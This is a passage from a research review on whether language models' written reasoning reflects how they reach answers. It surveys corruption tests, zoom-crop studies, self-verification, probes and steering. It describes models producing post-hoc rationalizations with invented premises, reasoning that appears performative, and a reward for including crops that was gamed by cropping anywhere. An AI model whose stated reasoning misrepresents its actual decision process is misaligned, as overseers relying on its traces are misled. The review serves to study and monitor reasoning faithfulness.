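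The Gemini figure probably overstates dependence, because the inserted text also acted as an instruction. Truncation had a different flaw. Cutting the trace probably broke the required answer format, which would explain why accuracy fell to 32.6%, below the 44.7% average for answering with no documents.

### Ignoring an error or correcting it

The near-zero results for the Claude models could mean that their answers did not depend on the written steps, or that the models corrected the mistakes. In the TV problem, the question still gives 24% after someone changes the figure in the trace to 20%. A model that compares the two, restores the right figure and answers 7.2% has responded well and may have used every other step, but it gives the same answer as a model that never used the trace.

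The text that follows the error can help separate these cases. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls a recovery faithful if the model identifies the error before fixing it, and unfaithful if the model recovers without mentioning the error. But a silent recovery doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. After the altered step, the model might write "24% of 30% is 7.2%" and take its answer from that new sentence, in which case it would have bypassed one step but still used a later one. This also applies to the bypass cases that Jia and Mu counted, since the model was free to write new steps after the error.

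Silent recovery may be less common when nobody has tampered with the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which models made an error of their own and fixed it without comment, and found them only where the model had probably seen the question during training.

Reasoning models often recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine models on problems all nine had solved. The changes included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and unrelated text. The models usually reached the right answer anyway, and larger models did so more reliably. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" often marked the recovery, which could more than triple the trace's length.

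A drop in accuracy after an edit does not always show that the altered content mattered. When von Recum and colleagues reworded a trace without changing its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and their accuracy fell. A study therefore needs edits that preserve meaning for comparison. The older model that Lanham and colleagues tested, however, was about as accurate with reworded reasoning as with the original.

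Resistance to errors also grows with model size. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models and found that inserted math errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. Larger models may be better at spotting the errors, better at answering straight from the question, or both. Final answers alone don't show which. Activation patching avoids one complication because it leaves no odd sentence in the text for the model to notice.

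Most corruption tests insert a step that the input contradicts. A model that checks its reasoning against the input will reject that step, and will then look as if it doesn't use its written reasoning.

Edits that correct a model's own mistake avoid this conflict, because the new step agrees with the input and the model has no good reason to reject it. Somov and colleagues tested both corrections and edits that spoiled correct work. On most tasks, models were less likely to follow the corrections, so the sensible rejection of wrong steps cannot be the whole explanation for answers that fail to follow an edit. The comparison isn't entirely even, since corrections apply only where the model had made a mistake, and those questions were probably harder for it. But an input check also makes a correction when it repairs a step, and these results suggest that the answer will often not follow the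 repair.

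## Checks the model carries out in its own reasoning

A model can also check its own reasoning as it writes. In the lighthouse example, it might place Kerrin Island in Dunmore, add "Let me look at the passage again", and repeat the sentence about the county. Unlike an outside judge's verdict, a self-check is part of the trace, so the model can use it in everything it writes afterwards. But the words alone do not show that the model went back to the passage, or that it would have changed its answer if the passage had contradicted it.

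Self-checks take two main forms. Some models look at the input again, for example by zooming into an image. Many also write steps such as "let me verify", in which they go over their earlier reasoning.

### Zooming into an image

Some vision-language models can use a zoom tool while they reason. The model selects a rectangle in the image, and software enlarges that part and adds the crop to the reasoning trace. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

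To find out whether the crops affect the answers, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran two tests. In one, they replaced each crop with a region that barely overlapped it and kept the text the same. In the other, GPT-4o inserted a mistake into the text, and the crops stayed the same. The results give two measures:

visual effect = accuracy with wrong crops − accuracy with the original trace

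textual effect = accuracy with wrong text − accuracy with the original trace

The table gives both effects in percentage points. V* and HR-Bench ask about small details in large images.

| Benchmark | DeepEyes, visual | DeepEyes, textual | Pixel-Reasoner, visual | Pixel-Reasoner, textual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | −1.05 | −13.09 | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 | −0.14 | −4.51 |
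| HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 | −0.55 | −3.16 |

Wrong crops barely changed accuracy, and none of the visual effects differed significantly from zero. All of the textual effects did.

The comparison between the two effects is uneven, however. GPT-4o was told to pick a wrong option from the question and write it into the text consistently. The altered text pointed to a particular wrong answer, which a model might copy, as Garcia's experiments showed. A wrong crop usually doesn't point to any answer, and the model still has the full image. Because the text was kept fixed, the model could also still get that information from any sentence that had already reported what the right crop showed.

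### What the reward paid for

Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training. It was given for correct answers and for including crops, whether or not the crops showed the right thing. A model could get the reward by zooming in anywhere and then answering correctly from its text.

They tested this by training the same starting model with different rewards and having GPT-4o try to answer the V* questions from the crops alone. A crop counted as sufficient if GPT-4o answered correctly. With a reward for correct answers and proper format, 28.8% of the traces had sufficient crops, compared with 7.9% with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages zooming. This supports their explanation of why the crops were poor.

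Their remedy adds a term for the quality of the crops:

reward = correct answer + correct format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

During training, sufficiency is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality compares the amount of cropped image with the average over the model's other attempts at the same question, so smaller crops score higher. With this factor, the crops covered about 4% of the image on V*, whereas without it the model learned to "zoom in" on the entire image, usually twice.

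### Better crops, but little more reliance on them

The next table compares Pixel-Reasoner with the model trained on the new reward, using V*.

| Measure | Pixel-Reasoner | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crops sufficient, according to GPT-4o | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| Crops sufficient, according to people | 43.7% | 71.7% |
| Visual effect, crops from the wrong place | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| Visual effect, crops replaced with noise | +0.55 | −3.14 |
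| Visual effect, relevant object masked | −1.09 | −2.62 |
| Textual effect | −8.20 | −17.80 |

The crops clearly improved. The visual effect also grew, but only from a net loss of three correct answers to a net loss of seven, out of fewer than 200 questions. The loss of seven is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the corresponding effects with noise and masking are not (p = 0.07 and 0.125). Each test also compares one model's effect with zero, so none of them shows that the two models differ from each other.

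On HR-Bench, the new model's visual effect was −0.63 at 4K and −1.66 at 8K, and neither was significant. The textual effect on V* more than doubled, so the visual effect was still about a fifth as large as the textual one.

The new model also learned from different reinforcement learning data than Pixel-Reasoner, so it is hard to attribute all of these changes to the reward. Liu and colleagues measured crop quality for models that differed only in their reward, but they did not report visual effects for those models. The remedy therefore produced much better crops and, at most, a small increase in how much the answers depended on them. This fits the invariance argument, because the added reward is based only on the crops.

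### Models that depend on their crops

Other models react to wrong crops very differently. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. They made the swaps while the model was still reasoning, so the text after each crop could change too.

| Model | V* accuracy without zoom | With zoom | With wrong crops | Runs that used up their zooms on wrong crops |
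|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The effects for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner remain small even when the text can change. DeepEyes was equally accurate without the zoom tool, so it probably had little need for the crops. The results for the last three models show that this does not apply to zooming in general.

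The large drops in accuracy overstate how much those models normally gain from their crops, because the models often detected that a crop did not show what they had requested, tried again, and ran out of attempts. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. Detecting the mismatch is also evidence that the models processed what the tool returned.

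Even so, the tool may not explain most of the improvement from training models to use it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that recent studies attribute most of this improvement to the model's own ability and not to the images the tool returns.

### Writing that one will look again

A model without a zoom tool can still write "let me check the image again". The image is still in its input, so the model could look at it again, but writing the sentence does not make it do so.

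Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this by changing the image partway through a model's reasoning. After the model had reasoned about one image, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in a similar image with a different correct answer, and let the model continue. They used 800 pairs of images and 15 models with downloadable weights.

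Most models continued as if the image had not changed. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. When the request to look again came as a new message from the user, its accuracy was 85.4%, even though its earlier reasoning was still in the context. The model could use the new image, but the sentence in its own trace rarely led it to do so. Measurements of attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input, fit this result. Attention to the image rose substantially after the user's message but only slightly after the added sentence.

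Models trained to reason at length did worse. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points of accuracy, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

Images do not normally change halfway through an answer, so a model has some reason to trust what it has already written. The researchers also chose when to add the sentence, and a model might look more carefully when it starts a check itself. But the image also changed without warning in the test with the user's message, and the model usually noticed the change there.

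Training data may teach models to use sentences about checking the input as filler. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) used a language model to fill gaps between reasoning steps in its training examples, and its instructions suggested connecting phrases including "Let's check the image again". A model trained on such examples may learn to write the phrase without learning to re-examine the image.

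### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Verification steps in text raise a similar question, because the model may have settled on its answer before it writes them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to look for signs of this. A model processes each token through a series of layers and converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers to estimate what the model is preparing to write.

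Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer this way after each reasoning step. They counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. Suppose the probability of "Ashby" passes 0.3 after step 1 of the lighthouse trace, but the name first appears in step 3. The two measures disagree on steps 1 and 2 and agree on step 3, so the timing agreement is one in three.

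Across nine models and seven benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9%, with individual results from 4% to 92%. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can miss when a model commits to a wrong one. It also shows when a model is ready to write the answer, which may be after the model has worked it out. In one math problem, the probability jumped from 0 to 1 only when the text stated the result, one step after deriving it.

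The most common kind of disagreement was a step during which the probability changed by less than 0.02. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps". They examined 1,704 of them in 314 traces, and the model never changed the answer it had committed to. They argue that real verification should have led to at least some revisions.

The selection partly guarantees that conclusion, because a step that revised the answer would almost certainly have moved its probability by more than 0.02 and been left out of the sample. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a check was empty. If a model rereads the passage and confirms that Kerrin Island is in Dunmore, its answer should stay the same, but the same check might have caught the error if step 2 had named Fenwick.

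The sample also includes steps that are not verification. In one trace, the correct answer had a probability of 0.97 after the first step, and the model then calculated five runners' average speeds to find the fastest. These were ordinary calculations, even though the model seemed to have already committed to an answer.

### Replacing the steps with unrelated text

A donor-corruption test gives more independent evidence because it measures the final answer rather than the probability used to select the steps. In 1,733 traces, Li and colleagues replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace, left the rest unchanged, and asked the model for the answer. For comparison, they did the same to a nearby step and to a random one.

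| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confabulated step | −0.2 points |
| Nearby step | −2.0 points |
| Random step | −2.1 points |

Replacing the confabulated steps made no detectable difference on average and did significantly less damage than replacing other steps. But the gap was only about 2 points, because no single step mattered much. The rest of the trace stayed in place, including any later statement of the answer, so the model could often have copied it.

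The average also combines opposite results. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the text did matter there. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the same change raised accuracy by 9.7 points.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the model's initial reasoning and had it write a correction. This raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on logical deduction problems from 27.5% to 77.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA from 87.5% to 65.0%. Each comparison used 40 questions.

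These changes show that a verification pass can alter many answers, for better or worse, but they do not always show that the pass found errors in the reasoning. Llama's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, rose from 0% to 40%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attempt probably often failed to produce a usable answer, and the second pass may simply have supplied one.

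### Corrections and confirmations

Verification looks better in studies of whole traces. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the role of each step in 1,260 traces and the links between steps. Reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and final answers about 6 times.

When a model explicitly corrected a step, the corrected version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The corrected version led to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original. Explicit corrections therefore usually improve the reasoning. However, most of the steps the models corrected had already been right, at least according to the judge model. The judge received only the earlier steps that each step was linked to, so it may have accepted steps that calculated correctly from a misread number.

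The doubts the model expressed in its text were also somewhat informative about whether a step was right. Steps it later endorsed were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps it rejected or doubted.

However, the link from a corrected step to the answer is inferred from the text, and the model may have reached the answer another way. Lee and colleagues compared these links with a causal measure, the change in a later step's probabilities when one step is hidden from the model. For one model on competition math, this measure predicted the links in the text little better than the assumption that each step depends on the ones just before it. The improvement from 64% to 84% is good evidence that corrections improve what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what produces the answer.

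Most checks don't correct anything. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in which models rechecked an intermediate result, and 85% to 95% of those steps only confirmed it. If 5% to 15% of the 19 checks in a typical *ReasoningFlow* trace made a correction, there would still be one to three corrections per trace, so both findings can be true.

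Long and colleagues also tried to stop the checks by inserting an instruction to move on whenever a model started one. This lowered average accuracy on math benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. When they stopped only checks that resembled earlier unnecessary ones, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.6. A small share of the checks therefore seems to provide most of the accuracy benefit. Some of the inserted instructions failed to stop the checking, so removing every check may have a larger effect.

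Checks that come after a first complete answer improve accuracy by a similar amount. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that they took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But a check's position in the trace is only a rough guide to whether it influences the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), steps that influenced the answer were often mixed in with steps that had almost no effect.

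### When a self-check affects the answer

A check has the most room to affect the answer when the model is still uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured this for individual crops in their study of zooming. They calculated the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, which gives a gap between −1 and 1. The contribution of a crop is then:

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

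| Model | Average gain | Zooms with a gap already above 0.95 | Gain on those zooms | Gain on other zooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.05 | 37% | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.06 | 21% | about 0 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 64% | about 0 | 0.55 |

Qwen3-VL-8B made most of its zooms when it was already almost certain of the correct answer, and what those zooms showed made no difference. In the remaining zooms, the real crop strongly favored the correct answer. For DeepEyes, the gap in favor of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of its apparent benefit from zooming did not depend on what the crop showed.

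Uncertainty also seems to prompt checks in text. In *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model's next-token predictions were less certain in the step just before a check than before other steps. The researchers also found and weakened a pattern of activations associated with starting a check. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the strongest intervention lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for QwQ-32B and 3.8 for the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The smaller model may have had more errors for its checks to catch, since it got 14% of the problems wrong without the intervention, compared with 7% for QwQ-32B.

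A self-check therefore has a causal effect when it either adds information that the trace lacks while the answer is still open or finds a wrong step, and the model then uses the result. A model can write "let me verify" without any of this happening. A visible correction that later steps rely on is better evidence of an effect than a confirmation, though the model may still have reached its answer directly from the input.

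An experiment on the lighthouse question could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would change the county in step 2 to Fenwick, then let the model continue once with its self-check and once with the check suppressed. If it answered Ashby with the check and Holt without it, the check would have changed the answer. If it answered Ashby both times, either it found the original county some other way or its answer did not depend on step 2.

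## Evidence on when the answer is formed

If a model forms its answer before it writes any steps, it may generate steps to fit that answer. When the answer is correct, as with Ashby in the lighthouse example, every step can be grounded in the input even if the trace is a post-rationalization.

Knowing when a model formed its answer narrows down which steps could have produced it, because a step cannot have produced an answer the model already had before writing that step. But timing alone does not show whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may combine the three facts internally before writing anything, in which case the early answer comes from the same reasoning the trace describes. It may also form its answer late and take it straight from the passage.

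### Three ways to look for an early answer

To build an answer probe, researchers have a model write traces for many questions and record its activations. They label each trace with the model's final answer, right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict that label from the activations. Then they apply the classifier to new questions at successive points, such as before the first word of the trace and a tenth of the way through. On questions with four options, accuracy near 25% is about what guessing would achieve, so the probe has not detected the final answer at that point.

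Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion):

- **Probe:** it combines the activations of all the tokens so far. Simpler probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer at once, as in the truncation tests of Lanham and colleagues.
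- **Text monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A" if there isn't one yet.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer well before the monitor can. In these cases, the model keeps writing as if the question were open, although its activations already predict its answer.

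### Recall questions and hard science questions

The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved together.

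The table compares how fast accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means the monitor improved at about the same rate as the other method.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

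Two MMLU questions illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the same option more than 90% probability from the end of the prompt onward. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an option that is correct in an older version of the language. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the answer in its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

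Some of the gap on easy questions is to be expected, because the monitor was told not to work out the answer itself and had to wait for the text to indicate one. A strong model also usually gets easy questions right, so a probe that detects which option the model recognizes as correct will predict its final answer even if the model hasn't settled on one yet. Still, the later text seems to add little. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

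According to the paper's abstract, moments when a model backtracks or has a sudden realization occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift. The counts support a weaker claim. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed above 90% throughout and 4.5% otherwise. Expressed doubt is therefore some evidence that the answer is still open, but models also express it when the probe stays above 90%.

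### Pushing the answer one way

Like activation patching, steering tests whether the answer depends on what a probe detects. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the answer changes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. They recorded activations at the last token before the trace, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe is the difference between two averages, one over questions the model went on to answer "yes" and one over those it answered "no":

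w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scores a new question higher the more closely its activations point in the direction w. On judging whether a sentence contains an anachronism and whether an action is socially acceptable, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

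The researchers then took questions a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w, pointing toward the wrong answer, at every token after the prompt. This flipped the answer often, and more often than adding a random vector of the same size did. Large random vectors also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing.

What the models wrote on the way to these wrong answers bears directly on input checks. In one example, a model steered toward calling a sports claim plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A judge model classified a random sample of 200 such traces:

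| What was wrong with the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| A false premise that would support the answer | 47 |
| True premises, but the answer does not follow | 40 |
| Both faults | 108 |
| Neither | 5 |

So 155 of the 200 contained a false premise, and a check with access to the facts could have caught most of them. But every one of these answers was wrong, and input checks expose a false account mainly when the answer is wrong.

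### Invented reasons and accurate ones

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a reasoning model's choice between calling a software tool and replying without one. Their probes predicted this choice before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The table shows how many decisions flipped under the strongest steering.

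| Model | Benchmark | Call → no call | No call → call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure here is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-calling direction.

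Two judge models compared each steered trace with the original. One of their categories, "confabulated support", covers invented facts, settings or user intentions that the prompt does not support, which are ungrounded steps. Across all flipped decisions on which both judges agreed, this category accounts for 108 of the 161 flips toward calling a tool, but only 4 of the 88 flips away from it.

The likely reason is that a model often has to invent something to justify a tool call it shouldn't make, whereas it can justify not making a call with a real detail. One user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model searched for one immediately. When steered away from the call, it noted that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as an example of a city and that the user hadn't named a state, then asked for more information. Both observations are accurate, so an input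 check would find little to reject, even though the steering caused the decision.

The judges had to pick one category per trace, so some traces in other categories may also contain unsupported claims. But the difference between 108 of 161 and 4 of 88 suggests that how well an input check detects post-rationalization depends heavily on which answer the model leans toward.

In both studies the steering continued while the model wrote its trace and its answer, so it may have changed the words of the answer directly instead of changing an early decision that shaped the rest. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. They also found that steering barely changed the answers of a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, even on the anachronism task, where the probe still worked well. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The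 results on tool use suggest the opposite for two other reasoning models, so it is unclear whether this explanation is right.

### Answers that start from a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied cases where the source of the early answer is known. They asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion that the answer is A. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They removed traces that mentioned the hint, so the remaining traces have no obvious sign of which kind they are.

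Probes applied before the model wrote anything detected the motivated cases with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned cases, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the entire trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, but it is a small model, and a stronger one might also do better.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on the model's activations to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could recover the hint at the end even when the model had not followed it, so recovering it doesn't show that the hint determined the answer. They did not test whether changing these activations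 would change what the model does.

More direct evidence comes from the trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues describe, in which a model worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4. In an analysis published in 2025, Anthropic researchers studied this case with circuit tracing, which breaks activations down into interpretable features and maps how those features affect one another and the output. Cox and colleagues cite the same work as a case of a model taking its answer from the prompt rather than from its intermediate reasoning.

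Jo (2026) points out in *Committed Before Reasoning* that this kind of analysis covers a single pass through a closed model. Such an analysis shows that backward reasoning happens, but not how often.

### A jump partway through the trace

On problems that a model can't solve outright, the answer has to form somewhere in the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded p, the probability the model gave to its preferred answer. The boundary is the sentence i that produced the largest rise:

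p(i) − p(i − 1)

Every trace has a largest rise, so the boundary is sharp only if that rise is much larger than the others. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest, so the answer usually arrived in one jump.

The jump came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA. But they kept only traces where the model had been wrong without reasoning. This excludes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the answer at the start, so both findings can be true. Garcia found that fewer than 5% of eventually correct answers were already correct after the first step, but this result also comes from problems that the model could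 rarely solve directly.

To see whether the text after the boundary still affected the answer, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition math problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed up to the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it. The two conditions are not quite equal, though. When the researchers changed the earlier part, they also deleted everything after the boundary, including any sentence that repeated the right numbers, whereas they left the earlier part intact when they changed the later part.

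Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. That claim is too strong for the last row of the table, where heavy corruption after the boundary still changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues also note that forcing an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, so the boundary marks the answer the model would give if forced to answer at that point.

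### The word the model is about to write

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raises an objection that applies to most of this work. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe will predict it correctly, and researchers may conclude that the model has decided on its answer when it is only about to write the option's name.

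Suppose a model working on the lighthouse question writes "The seat of Fenwick is Holt" and later concludes that the answer is Ashby. A probe might pick up Holt just before the model writes "Holt", and Ashby just before it writes "Ashby", in both cases because the model is about to write that word.

To distinguish the option a model will mention next from its final answer, Han and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict each from the same activations. They applied both probes just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, when the right one had not yet appeared. The task was a set of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers.

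| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The probes predicted what the model was about to write but almost nothing about what it would conclude. Results were similar as Qwen3.5-4B approached its conclusion. Probe accuracy for the final answer was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. This drop fits a signal about the next word better than a settled decision, which should still be detectable after the model has written it down.

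To check whether the low scores for the final answer were due to a weak probe, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 0.221 to 0.317, so the probe could detect a faint signal of that form. A model might still encode its answer in another form that the probe would miss.

The models may also not have formed an early answer to these puzzles. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance, and Llama-3.1-8B was at chance when it answered directly. The result shows that a probe can detect an upcoming word rather than a decision, but not that this explains the early answers on MMLU.

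Han and colleagues report a counterexample themselves. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that covered the whole trace so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by 23. The final answer was detectable by a margin of 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option, which the next word cannot explain.

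The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary these separately, but some of the probes failed to train, so it isn't known which difference matters.

In another test they did not reproduce early decoding at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe a quarter of the way through the trace predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end it reached 91.5%. This probe covered only the latest 64 tokens, so it was weaker than the original. Boppana and colleagues also found that accuracy for distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters stayed flat until late in the trace, so the result may reflect the model's size more than a failed replication.

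The objection is strongest for probes applied in the middle of a trace, where the model keeps naming options. It is weaker for the probes that Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. applied just before the model started reasoning.

### Decodable, causally active and irrevocable

"The model already knows its answer" can mean any of three things:

- **Decodable:** a probe can predict the answer from the activations.
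- **Causally active:** changing those activations changes the answer.
- **Irrevocable:** nothing the model goes on to write will change the answer. Only this amounts to commitment in the strict sense.

Researchers can sometimes decode information from a model's activations without being able to control its output by changing them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Probes reliably detected whether a column received a carried 1. Dalton then swapped activations between problems with opposite carries, which should have changed one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted sum in at most 12.5% of cases, and another never did in 64 attempts. The model may not use the carry in the form that the probe detects, or the swaps may have missed the place where the model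 uses it.

Activations can also affect one output and not another. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one option with those from just before a different option. The model then mentioned the different option 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the trace began. When the researchers replaced the trace with three dots, the models changed their answers only 2% to 14% of the time, so the original reasoning was mostly unnecessary. But when they replaced it with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time. The trace can therefore still influence an answer that was formed early, and a repair that alters a step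 could change the outcome.

Models also change their answers on their own. Before the boundary that Scalena and colleagues identified, GPT-OSS 20B often had a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, which it later revised.

A small study by Jo may show the same thing. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then examined some of the runs with a second model, trained to answer questions about activations. Six of the examined runs ended in "drive", and in five of those the second model still output "walk" just before Qwen gave its answer. The second model usually output "drive" on unrelated text, so it had no general bias toward walking. But six runs are very few, and the second model may have picked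 up the preceding discussion of walking instead of a decision.

### Grounding before and after the answer settles

No study appears to score how well steps are grounded before and after a model commits to its answer. Li and colleagues use a timing measure that compares the model's internal answer with its text, but they sorted steps by how much the answer's probability changed, not by whether the input supported them. The steered traces come closest, but researchers imposed the answer in those traces from outside.

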